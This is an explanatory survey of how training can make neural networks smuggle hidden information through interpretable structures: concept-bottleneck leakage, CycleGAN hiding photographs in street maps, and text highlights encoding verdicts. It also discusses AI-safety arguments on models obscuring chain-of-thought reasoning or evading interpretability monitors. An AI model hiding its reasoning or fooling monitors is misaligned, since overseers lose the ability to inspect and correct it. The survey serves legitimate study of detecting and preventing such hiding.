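# Whether Training Leads Neural Networks to Bypass Imposed Interpretable Structure

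## Why training might reward hidden information or a bypass

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. With the right weights, a network can name the bird in a photograph with high accuracy, but a person who inspects the weights will usually learn nothing about how the network produced the name. One response is to impose structure by making the network's computation pass through an intermediate form that people can read, such as scores for named concepts, modules with assigned jobs, highlighted words, or a written chain of reasoning. Readers of this form should then know what the answer is based on.

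Training usually rewards right answers, and a network can sometimes get more answers right by carrying extra information in the interpretable structure, bypassing it, or using its labels for something other than their stated meanings. This idea is easy to overstate, so this section examines where the reward comes from and how large it is.

### Training a network to name what it sees

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For a network that chooses among categories, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct category, measured in nats. A fifty-fifty guess between two species gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while giving the correct species a probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01. Gradient descent calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, then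 moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples. The procedure doesn't take into account what any part of the network should mean, except where designers write that meaning into the loss.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues give the standard example of imposing interpretable structure on a network. They trained a network on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and made it score 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, before it named the species. The network predicts the species from those scores alone, so the layer of scores is a bottleneck. The part of the network that runs from photograph to scores is the writer, and the part from scores to species is the reader. A birdwatcher who sees that the network has mistaken brown wings for black can correct the score by hand and watch the prediction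 change, which an ordinary network doesn't allow.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the pair. In independent training, the writer learns to predict the annotated attributes, while the reader learns separately from the true attribute values. In sequential training, the writer learns in the same way and then stays fixed, and the reader learns from the writer's scores, errors included. In joint training, both learn at once, and gradient descent lowers a single sum:

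total loss = label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The label loss measures the error in the species, each concept loss measures the error in one attribute, and λ is a weight that the designers choose. The result approaches an ordinary network as λ shrinks towards zero, and sequential training as λ grows without limit. Joint training adjusts the writer's weights in response to the reader's errors. If a slightly higher wing-colour score would have helped the reader predict the species, the label loss pushes the writer's weights towards producing one, whatever colour the wings are.

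Training the writer and reader independently keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025). But it tends to perform worse, because the reader is trained on perfect attribute values and must then work with the writer's imperfect ones. Designers who want accuracy therefore have a reason to let the two parts adapt to each other.

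### Three failures and two kinds of pressure

Hidden encoding is information that the readable form carries beyond its plain meaning. In the bird network, scores of 0.92 and 0.88 for black wings both mean "very probably black". If the part of the network that reads the scores uses the difference to tell one species from another, the scores carry information that a birdwatcher would miss.

A bypass is a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the readable form. If the reader receives the photograph as well as the scores, it can name the species from the photograph and ignore the scores. Koh and colleagues note that a bypass also interferes with correction by hand, because nobody can then edit one concept in isolation. Designers sometimes build one anyway. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes such paths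 as a pragmatic response to concept lists that omit something the task needs.

Meaning shift happens when a labelled unit or module comes to represent something other than its label while the final answers stay right. Suppose the writer put beak shape in the slot marked "wing colour" and wing colour in the slot marked "beak shape", and the reader swapped its weights to match. The species predictions and the label loss would not change. Only the concept losses tie the names to the slots, and many designs with named parts have no equivalent of a concept loss.

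Distinguishing these problems matters because they need different remedies. Rounding the scores targets hidden encoding but does not remove a bypass, and cutting a side route does not correct swapped labels.

The pressure also differs in its source. Task pressure rewards correct outputs alone, regardless of how the readable form looks. Extra information then appears in the bottleneck because the reader can use it. Monitor pressure is reward or penalty that depends on how the readable form looks to a grader. Imagine an inspector who looks over the bird network's scores and penalizes it whenever they suggest that it judged by the background. Training can lower the penalty either by making the network stop using the background or by making its scores stop showing that it does. The concept loss doesn't fit neatly into either category. It grades the readable form by comparing each score with an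 answer key, but it penalizes hidden encoding, whereas an inspector can encourage it.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a language model against a monitor that sees only its outputs can still make its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, look safer than it is.

Training can produce a private code between writer and reader without any intention to hide information, because gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss. This can happen even in a bird classifier, which has no plans and no model of its programmers. Steganography means concealing a message inside innocent-looking material. Arbital's *Cognitive steganography* describes a deliberate version, in which an AI that already intends to deceive its programmers moves its plans to where their tools cannot read them, or disguises them.

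Sharkey (2022), in *Circumventing interpretability*, similarly distinguishes passive methods of evading interpretation, which arise during normal learning, from active ones, which an AI carries out by its own actions. He worries more about the passive methods. The main active method, in which an AI steers its own training, would require the AI to know its own weights in detail and how to change them. He thinks an AI that capable would have better means of escape than fooling an interpretability tool.

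### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements from a real network. Two equally common species match on every attribute in the list but differ in leg colour, which the designers left out. The photographs are backlit, so the wings are hard to see. In photographs that look like these, the wings are black 90% of the time for both species. A score of 0.90 for "black wings" therefore minimises the average concept loss. Because the reader receives 0.90 every time, it can only guess between the species, with a loss of 0.693 nats.

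The writer, however, receives the whole photograph, including the legs. Leg colour gives it a hidden label bit, 1 for one species and 0 for the other. Suppose it outputs a wing score of 0.92 when the bit is 1 and 0.88 when the bit is 0. The average concept loss rises by about 0.0023 nats, from 0.3251 to 0.3273. A reader that distinguishes the two scores can now identify the species, which reduces the label loss by up to 0.693 nats. With the full reduction, encoding the bit lowers the joint loss unless λ × 0.0023 exceeds 0.693, which requires a λ above about 300.

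For comparison, Koh and colleagues chose a λ of 0.01 for their bird network. (They used 1 for a second network that graded knee X-rays, but that one had a squared-error loss, so the figure does not compare directly.)

The concept loss penalizes a hidden code less as the code gets fainter. Shifting a predicted probability by δ from the true frequency p adds approximately δ² / (2p(1 − p)) to the loss. A shift ten times smaller therefore adds a hundred times less, yet the part of the network that reads the code can in principle recover just as much information.

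| Score when the bit is 1 / when it is 0 | Extra concept loss (nats) | Largest gain to the reader (nats) | λ needed to make the code unprofitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.90 | 0 | 0 | no code to deter |
| 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.0023 | 0.693 | about 300 |
| 0.902 / 0.898 | 0.000022 | 0.693 | about 30,000 |

Spreading the message across several attributes reduces the penalty further. If ten attributes are as uncertain as wing colour, shifting each by a tenth as much gives the same total signal when the shifts are added up, with a tenth of the total penalty.

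Concept accuracy, the usual check on a bottleneck, would not detect any of this. It counts any score above 0.5 as "black wings", and every score in the table is above 0.5, so it stays at exactly 90%. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) argues more generally that high concept accuracy is not enough to show that a model's concepts keep their human meaning.

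### What limits the trick

Rounding concept scores is the bluntest way to block hidden information. If the designers pass on only a yes or a no, then 0.92 and 0.88 both become "yes", and any information encoded in the difference is lost. This is why *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) ties information leakage, the usual name for hidden encoding in concept scores, to soft scores, which are unrounded probabilities, rather than hard scores, which are cut off at a threshold. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as whatever the soft scores reveal about the label beyond what the hard scores do.

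Rounding can still let hidden information through. When a concept is equally likely to be true or false, the best score is 0.50, and a writer can flip the rounded answer by moving between 0.51 and 0.49. This adds only 0.0002 nats to the loss and doesn't reduce accuracy. The rounding step protects the designers here because it has no slope, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal through it.

Adding noise to the scores removes the advantage of a fainter code. Suppose the designers add random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to each score on its way to the reader, after the program has computed the concept loss. The reader can then tell 0.92 from 0.88 only slightly better than chance. For small shifts, its gain is roughly δ² / 2σ², which shrinks with the square of the shift, just as the added concept loss does. The ratio of the gain to the added loss is p(1 − p) / σ², which is 9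 in this example and doesn't depend on δ. A λ of 9 is therefore enough where the designers previously needed 300 or 30,000, though it is still 900 times the weight in the real bird network.

A weak reader gains less from hidden information, but training still rewards hiding it. The bird network's reader is a single linear layer, which multiplies each score by a number and adds up the results. It works on scores in their log-odds form, where 0.92 and 0.88 are about 0.45 apart. To turn that gap into 99% confidence about the species, it must multiply the score by about 20, and for the smaller shift by about 200. If the designers hold the multiplier to 1, the larger shift lowers the species loss by only 0.11 nats and the smaller one by 0.01, but these gains are still far larger than the 0.0023 and 0.000022 nats that the shifts add to the loss on the scores.

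Everything above assumes that the reader needs information the true concept values don't provide. If those values already determine the species, a message about the species is redundant. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this condition as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the label Y. He argues that real lists of concepts rarely meet it, because annotating many concepts is costly and it is hard to guess in advance which ones a task will need.

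Even a complete list of labels can omit useful information when the part of the model that predicts them is uncertain. Suppose two species differ only in whether their wing and tail match in colour, and a photograph clearly shows a match but not which colour it is. The true labels would identify the species, but two separate scores of 0.50 do not, because they cannot convey that the colours match.

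### Where the argument came from

AI safety researchers came to the same problem when they considered whether to train networks on the output of interpretability tools, software that turns a network's internal states into something people can inspect. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) liked the idea because human feedback on how a model reaches its decisions might teach it to make the right decisions for the right reasons. They added in a parenthesis that optimising a model to look right in an interface could end with the model "fooling us".

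Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, compared the proposal to asking students to show their work, and noted the same risk of a model that only looks transparent. The post also describes a more cautious use of the tools, which is to train the model without them, audit it with them afterwards, and start again if the audit finds a problem.

The best-known statement of this concern is item 27 of *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, June 2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. According to the item, optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. The edited version on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website reads: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The item gives no experiment and no estimate of how the pressure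 divides between the two results. It is also about pressure from a monitor, whereas the bird network's code arises without a detector, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, doubted that an interpretability tool would keep working if used directly in training, and was keener on auditing finished models. He also reported that some people he had discussed it with had the opposite intuition. They thought a skilled deceiver might defeat the tool, but gradient descent would have to pass through clumsy deceivers first, and the tool would penalise those. If that is right, training on the tool steers the network away from both kinds of deception. This seems like the best reply available to Yudkowsky's item, but it depends on the path training takes, which nobody can settle by argument.

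Sharkey warned that including interpretability tools in the loss function risks pushing unsafe representations into forms the tools can't detect. He preferred to use the tools as a validation set, which helps decide which models to keep but sends no gradient back into them. This still selects for models that pass the tools' checks, but much more weakly than training on those checks would.

He also proposed testing for evasion by penalising a network whenever the tool detects a harmless fact in it, such as that Paris is the capital of France, while still giving the network tests that require the fact. If the tool stops detecting the fact but the network keeps passing the tests, the network must hold the fact in a form that the tool misses.

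In August 2022, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* extended the bird network argument to language models, where word choice, rather than the second decimal, can carry the hidden information. The post proposed that hidden encoding in written reasoning needs only two things, flexible wording and optimisation. Wording is flexible because different sentences can mean roughly the same thing, such as "I'm hungry" and "I could use a snack". In the post's example of optimisation, a model writes many chains of reasoning and is trained on the ones that led to success. If an accidental habit of wording goes along with success, training strengthens it. The post states explicitly that none of this involves deception.

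Later writers have mostly argued about the exchange rate. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts Yudkowsky's sentence, but holds that some techniques might fix a good deal of misalignment with negligible loss of interpretability. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* calls the question empirical, but takes seriously the fear that companies will make the tools auditors rely on less effective. In *Intentional design*, the company Goodfire says it wants to shape what a model learns from each example without pushing against gradient descent. A reply in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* argues that the pressure would move into whatever parts of the model people do not yet understand. Each view could be right about some systems. In the toy arithmetic, adding noise moved the exchange rate from 30,000 to 9, so the rate can vary widely.

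### What the argument needs

Training would reward hiding information only if doing so improved the model's score. One commenter on *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* asked why a model that already has a useful fact would encode it in its wording when it could write the fact down. Often this would bring no benefit. Hiding information helps when the list of concepts has no entry for a useful feature such as leg colour, when a later step loses access to what an earlier step had, or when a grader penalizes stating the information openly.

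The channel also needs enough capacity to carry the information, and some channels have far more than others. The August post suggested that a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's word probabilities have drifted from those of the original model, would push a code into choices of wording where it incurred no penalty. Another commenter objected that the penalty applies to those choices too. The post's author agreed but replied that the penalty would still be smallest where the original model was already unsure what to write.

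Text conveys less hidden information per nat of divergence than the bird network does. If two phrasings are equally likely, letting a hidden bit choose between them adds 0.693 nats of divergence and conveys 0.693 nats of information. That is one nat conveyed per nat of divergence, compared with 300 for the wing score. The difference arises because a reader of text sees only the chosen word, whereas the bird network's reader receives the probability itself, to as many decimals as the computer stores.

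Finally, even a code that would lower the total loss won't be learned unless training can find it. In the bird network, training can find it easily. The concept loss is flat at a score of 0.90, so a tiny change in the score barely raises it, while the label loss has a slope as soon as the reader gives the wing score any weight. Gradient descent therefore starts to separate the two species' scores at once. The gap between the scores then gives the label loss a slope with respect to the reader's weight, so the gap and the weight grow together. A cipher that works only when complete provides no such slope. Neither does a code that has to pass through sampled words, where training must hit on a useful habit by chance before it can reinforce it.

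Scores can carry extra information even without joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) found such information in the scores of a writer trained sequentially, with no training signal from the reader. Soft scores carry traces of the input whether or not training rewards this, and a reader trained later can learn to use those traces.

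## Image translation: aerial photographs hidden in street maps

The bird network's hidden code came from a calculation of what training would reward. In 2017, researchers showed that a real network had learned a similar code, hidden in images instead of concept scores. The network was trained with CycleGAN, a method for translating images from one style to another that Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. CycleGAN can learn to turn horses into zebras, or aerial photographs into street maps, without matched pairs of images. Its designers wanted good translations rather than interpretable networks, but the method passes each aerial photograph through a form that people can read, a street map.

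### Two translators and two demands

CycleGAN trains two translators at once. F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and G turns a map y into a photograph G(y).

The adversarial loss makes the outputs look realistic. A discriminator network learns to distinguish real maps from generated ones, while F learns to produce maps that the discriminator classifies as real. Another discriminator does the same for G's photographs. This loss alone doesn't ensure that a map matches its photograph, because F could produce a realistic map of the wrong place and the discriminator would still classify it as real.

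The cycle-consistency loss is meant to tie each map to its photograph. It requires that an image translated into the other style and back should return unchanged:

cycle loss = average of |G(F(x)) − x| + average of |F(G(y)) − y|

The bars denote the sum of absolute pixel differences between two images. Training minimises the two adversarial losses plus λ times the cycle loss, and Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10. They point out that this amounts to training two autoencoders, networks that copy their input to their output through an intermediate form. For photographs, that form is the map, so the map is a bottleneck that F writes and G reads, and the two train jointly.

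A street map holds much less information than a photograph, so one map fits a vast number of photographs that differ in details such as roof colour or the position of trees. G could not reliably reconstruct these details from the visible map alone, and the cycle loss would penalise every error. If F drew the details openly, the discriminator would reject the map. Both losses can be low only if the map carries the details in a form the discriminator does not detect. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) note in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that the discriminator is poorly placed to detect them because it never receives a real and a generated version of the same scene.

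### The dots on the roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, with 500 passes through the data. The trained network then converted a photograph it had not seen in training into a map, and converted that map back into a photograph. The result was nearly identical to the original, including a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though the map showed that roof as a plain grey patch. The same thing happened with nearly every aerial photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

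To find where the dots had gone, they used adaptive histogram equalisation, which exaggerates contrast around each pixel. It revealed a fine texture in the grey areas of the generated map that was absent from a real map given the same treatment.

They next added random noise z to the map and measured how much the rebuilt photograph changed, averaging over 50 photographs:

V = average of |G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))|

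V came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of three brightness levels out of 256, which the eye can't see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. But noise that varied smoothly over a couple of pixels had little effect. Chu and colleagues concluded that most of the information about the photograph was in a faint, high-frequency signal, one that changes from pixel to pixel, rather than in the visible roads and blocks.

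Any network could perform poorly on noisy input, so Bashkirova and colleagues ran, in effect, a control, using frames from a video game and colour-coded maps of the objects in them. When CycleGAN translated a map into a frame and back, the error grew in proportion to the noise added to the intermediate frame, which has ample room to show everything in the map. When it translated a frame into a map and back, the error rose sharply and then levelled off, as one would expect if a little noise destroyed a hidden message.

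Chu and colleagues also tested whether the signal had structure. They edited a tree into a grass field at one spot, then at another, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees and no stray artefacts. G therefore tolerates F's faint changes well, even though random noise of similar size disrupts its output. But adding the "tree" change to an entirely different map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code does not simply assign each object a fixed pattern.

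### Making a map yield a chosen photograph

If faint changes to a map control the photograph G produces, it should be possible to make G produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues picked a target photograph x\* and an unrelated map y, then used gradient descent to adjust the map's pixels, with G's weights fixed, to minimize |G(y) − x\*|. From virtually any starting map, they obtained one that looked unchanged but that G turned into the target. The altered map is an adversarial example, an input changed imperceptibly to force a particular output.

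The cycle loss has almost the same form as this attack, but training adjusts the weights of F, so that F produces such maps by itself, and it also adjusts G. The paper describes G as "cooperating" because the change to a map needed to make G produce a chosen photograph got smaller as training went on. The bird network's arithmetic showed the same feedback between the part that writes the information and the part that reads it.

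### What the hiding required

The translators were image networks trained on about 2,000 pictures. Gradient descent on two ordinary losses was enough to produce this behaviour, so explaining it doesn't require supposing any intention. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) class the case as collusion in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour. They cite it as evidence that such behaviour is not limited to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

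No one trained the network against a monitor that looked for hidden messages, either. The map's discriminator does push F to keep the details faint, because it grades how the readable form looks, but similar hiding occurs without a discriminator. In *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022) trained a network to give every pixel of a street photograph 20 scores, one for each class such as road, bus or traffic sign. The training loss compared the scores with an answer key, much as the concept losses did for the birds, and did not include a discriminator for them. A second network rebuilt the photograph from the scores. The scores still picked up what the paper calls watermarks, faint traces of the photograph that made rebuilding it too easy.

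A shortage of visible room may not be necessary for hiding information either. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, used CycleGAN to turn drawings of cell nuclei into synthetic microscope images. In their worst example, the image showed a single nucleus, yet the second translator recovered the entire drawing almost perfectly. The image had plenty of room to show the other nuclei, but the discriminator was unlikely to penalize their absence because a microscope image with few nuclei still looks real.

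Hiding was easy in these systems partly because an image can hold so much data. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. Nudging each up or down by one level could store 196,608 bits, or about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a JPEG of the same picture. *Style as Cover* (2026) reports that networks built to hide images can fit a full-colour picture inside another of the same resolution. Systems that reconstruct through written text, such as natural language autoencoders, have far less capacity.

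The other is joint training, in which G became more sensitive to faint signals while F was learning to send them. Chu and colleagues did not train either translator with the other held fixed, so their experiments can't separate the code that the two developed together from any traces of the photograph that F would have left in its maps anyway. They also did not estimate how many bits the maps concealed.

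### Defences and their costs

Bashkirova and colleagues tried the obvious defence of adding noise to the map before G receives it, in both training and testing. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.06, or about eight brightness levels. They also tried a "guess" loss, which uses an extra discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and must identify the reconstruction.

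To measure hiding, they replaced every pixel of the generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use, and checked how much worse the reconstruction became. On Google Maps data, this gap was 21.8 for the ordinary CycleGAN, 12.3 with noise and 7.5 with the guess loss. Both defences also made the maps slightly more accurate. The noise result is the cleaner comparison, because the guess-loss network was also trained with cycle-loss weights of 1 and 2 instead of 10, which alone reduces the reward for hiding. On the video game frames, the guess-loss network still hid information about some road markings in its output.

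The noise level has to be tuned. The researchers chose the smallest amount that removed details from the reconstructions that a map should leave out, such as road texture. This method works only if designers already know what the readable form should omit.

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt got their best results by rounding the class scores. The table shows segmentation quality, measured as the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes, and reconstruction quality, measured in decibels, where higher values mean a closer match. The middle column is the number of bits multiplied by 20, the number of scores.

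| Bits per score after rounding | Bits per pixel | Segmentation (%) | Reconstruction (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | – | 39.4 | 25.37 |
| 4 | 80 | 43.3 | 25.54 |
| 3 | 60 | 42.9 | 24.48 |
| 2 | 40 | 45.1 | 25.30 |
| 1 | 20 | 7.7 | 24.38 |

The reconstruction results cast doubt on the researchers' view that the improvement at two bits meant the watermarks had gone. That setting still allowed 40 bits per pixel, more than the 24 in an ordinary colour photograph, and the rebuilt photographs were almost as good as before. Unlike in the bird network, the training procedure treated the rounding step as if it had a slope, so the writer could still learn to encode information in rounded scores. At one bit, the class labels became nearly useless, but the photographs could still be rebuilt at 24.38 dB. The scores probably encoded mostly the picture rather than the classes, though only one figure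 is reported for each setting.

Utz and colleagues compared three defences on images of nuclei. They trained a second network on the synthetic images from each and measured how well it found real nuclei, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections.

- Removing the highest 50% of frequencies from the image before the second translator received it raised F1 from 68.6% to 74.0%. The filter also erases real fine detail, such as spots inside nuclei.
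- A denoising network between the translators, an idea from Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, reached 74.7%, but some nuclei missing from the image still reappeared in the rebuilt drawing. It also takes more computation.
- Random noise appeared to stop the hiding but made training unstable. F1 averaged 50.3%, with a standard deviation of 37 points over three runs.

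Even with the filter, the images did not match the original drawings, but the drawings rebuilt from the images matched them better. The reader no longer used information that people couldn't see, but the writer still left things out.

Training with noise can also make a network hide information more robustly. *From Pixel Modification to Generative Synthesis*, a survey of image hiding, describes a system called HiDDeN, whose designers put a noise layer between the hiding and decoding networks for this purpose. Training then produced redundant codes that survived the noise. A noise defence must therefore be strong enough to leave little capacity even for a code built to withstand it, and noise that strong may also damage the legitimate content.

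Hidden pictures may be easier to detect than to prevent. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) reports that one decoder can recover images hidden by several networks, without any information about the network it attacks. But those networks were built to hide pictures, so the result may not apply to a code that arose as a by-product of training.

Other researchers have tried to remove the need to hide information in the map. The simplest way is to drop the requirement that the photograph be reconstructed from the map, but Zhu and colleagues had already found that a cycle loss in one direction alone did not constrain the translation enough. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map a fourth channel, beside red, green and blue, to hold information that the visible map cannot. *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018) similarly added extra variables so that one map could correspond to many photographs.

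*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to features found in only one of the two styles, such as place names, which appear on maps but not in photographs. An extra network separates these features and passes them along an explicit path, while noise disrupts any hidden path. On French maps, the share of pixels within a small tolerance of the true colour rose from 57.6% for CycleGAN to 74.8% for StegoGAN, partly because the network stopped inventing place names. However, training is more complicated and has two more weights to set. One determines how much counts as having no counterpart, which Wu and colleagues admit is subjective.

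The cycle loss is still in use. In *UniCycleFlow*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the two translators with a single network that runs forwards to make a map and backwards to make a photograph. They still train it to recover the original photograph from the map, which rewards it for hiding detail in the map.

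## Text highlights that encode the answer in the choice of words

A few words copied from a text can hide far less information than a generated street map, which has room for kilobytes of hidden detail. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used such words as a bottleneck to show what a network bases its judgement of a text on.

Their method, known as selective rationalisation, uses two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, called the rationale. A predictor receives only those words and gives the answer. Nobody tells the selector which words matter. The two networks train jointly to lower one cost:

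cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words picked) + λ₂ × (number of switches between picked and unpicked words)

The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, which average 145 words and cover appearance, smell and palate in turn. About 1,000 of the reviews had annotations showing which sentences described which aspect. When the system rated appearance, 96.3% of the words it picked came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model, which weights words by importance. This is a good result, but the measure counts any word or full stop in the right sentence as correct.

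The method is appealing because the predictor cannot use words it never receives. But the selector has read the whole text, and its choice of words can also carry information. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes withholding the other words as ensuring that the selected ones were responsible for the classification.

### A full stop for good, a comma for bad

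Suppose every review contains a full stop and a comma. The selector uses the whole review to decide whether it is favourable, then highlights a full stop if it is and a comma if it isn't. Once the predictor has learned this rule, it is right whenever the selector is. A person reading the explanation sees only a highlighted full stop or comma.

This code yields a lower value of the cost function than an honest highlight does. Highlighting the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" adds a penalty of 6λ₁ + 2λ₂, while highlighting a full stop in the middle of a review adds λ₁ + 2λ₂. The code's prediction error need not be higher, and may be lower, because a short phrase can miss evidence elsewhere in the review. In the bird network, the concept loss penalized a hidden code at least slightly, whereas here the penalty meant to keep explanations readable encourages one.

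Instead of using punctuation, the selector could pick the first word for a bad review and the last word for a good one. If the predictor can see positions, one pick from a 145-word review can convey about 7 bits, and a verdict of good or bad needs only one bit. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls such highlights Trojan explanations and notes that the formal definition of a faithful explanation does not rule them out.

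Training still has to find the code, and it has no smooth gradient to follow when the code passes through sampled words. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe how a code could start by accident. A half-trained selector might happen to pick full stops slightly more often in favourable reviews. The predictor would learn this correlation, and training would then reward the selector for strengthening it. They show a real example, which they say they cherry-picked, in which the whole rationale for a favourable verdict on a beer's appearance was a full stop.

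To test the idea, they trained a selector to pick about 10% of the words, with no reward for accuracy, and trained a predictor on its picks. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same picks, so the picks contained little real sentiment. But the first predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorised accidental patterns in the training set. A stable code shared with the selector should have worked on new reviews too.

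Liu and colleagues also tested the predictor with an attacker, a network that picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong verdict. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a good review, the attacker can pick one from a bad review. The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary selector and predictor, though reviews with mixed opinions also contained words that really supported the wrong verdict. They then trained the predictor to give each verdict a 50% probability when shown the attacker's picks. The attacker's success rate fell to about 50%, and the rationales matched human annotations better than the standard method's did in all nine beer-review comparisons. The largest gain in F1 was from 48.8% to 57.8%.

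### Checking the words left behind

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, had earlier named the problem degeneration. To address it, they added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the verdict from the words the selector didn't pick. If the selector signals the answer with trivial words, the real evidence stays among those leftover words. Training rewards the selector when the main predictor does better than the complement predictor by a set margin.

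They tested this on two kinds of selector, one that followed the original design and one they called introspective. The introspective selector first predicts the verdict from the full review, then uses that verdict as an extra input when picking words. They introduced it to improve accuracy, but it also makes a code easier to learn because the selector already has the answer. The first two columns below come from reviews covering several aspects of a beer, with 10% of the words picked. The last column comes from a second dataset, which contains only sentences about appearance.

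| Selector | Accuracy (%) | Picked words in the right sentences (%) | Accuracy from leftover words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1 | 86.1 | 74.6 |
| Original, with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 73.2 |
| Introspective | 87.1 | 68.4 | 85.8 |
| Introspective, with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 73.6 |

Without the complement predictor, the introspective selector nearly matched the 87.6% accuracy of a network that read the full reviews, but its highlights were much worse. The words it left out predicted the verdict even better than the words left out by a random selection, which gave 83.1% accuracy. Adding the complement predictor fixed most of this problem but lowered accuracy by about one point.

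The original selector did much better when Yu and colleagues trained it to predict numerical ratings, as Lei and colleagues had done, with 90.1% of its picks falling in the right sentences. They think a rating gives the selector finer feedback than a good-or-bad label, which makes it less likely to encode the answer in its choice of words. The design can therefore lead to degeneration but does not always do so.

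They also showed people only the words outside the highlights. With the introspective selector and complement predictor, people said they could not tell the verdict 54.0% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the original method. Their guesses were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5%. Chance is 50%, so some evidence was still outside the highlights.

### An evaluator trained on random subsets

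The same failure occurs with images. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) tested L2X, an earlier method that trains a selector and predictor jointly, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When the selector could show only one of an image's 784 pixels, the predictor still named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't show the shape of a digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's position.

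They also proved that the training objective favours this. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best jointly trained solution under a penalty on the number of features picked will pick at most one.

EVAL-X, a separate network built to detect such codes, learns to predict the label from random subsets of the input. During training, each feature has a 50% chance of staying visible, whatever the label is, so the pattern of visible features carries no information about the label and EVAL-X can learn only from their values. Researchers then give it the features the selector chose. If its accuracy is much lower than the original predictor's, the predictor was relying on which features were chosen.

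Jethani and colleagues used the same idea to build an explanation method, REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random subsets and its selector against that predictor. Their comparison method, BASE-X, uses the same optimisation procedure but trains the selector and predictor jointly. INVASE, another earlier method, also trains them jointly.

| Method | Training | Own predictor's accuracy on MNIST (%) | Evaluator's accuracy (%) |
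|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | joint | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | joint | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | joint | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | separate | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The difference between BASE-X and REAL-X is the best evidence that joint training caused most of the encoding. BASE-X encoded some 1s and 7s by selecting almost no pixels. The figure for L2X is less exact, because an image with one visible pixel would almost never occur in the evaluator's training, but a fall from 96.0% to 11.4% leaves little doubt that L2X encoded the answer.

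About half of the chest X-rays showed an enlarged heart, and the evaluator's accuracy was only 52% to 54% on the parts selected by the jointly trained methods. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' highlights on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29.

An independent evaluator can still give a good score to a poor explanation. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) took a model's verdict on a film review and highlighted the words in the review most typical of that verdict in the training data. The highlights used no other information about the model. With 10 words, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, and with 100 it was 92.4%, almost equal to the model's own 92.5%. Such words do suggest the verdict, but they don't show how the model reached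 it.

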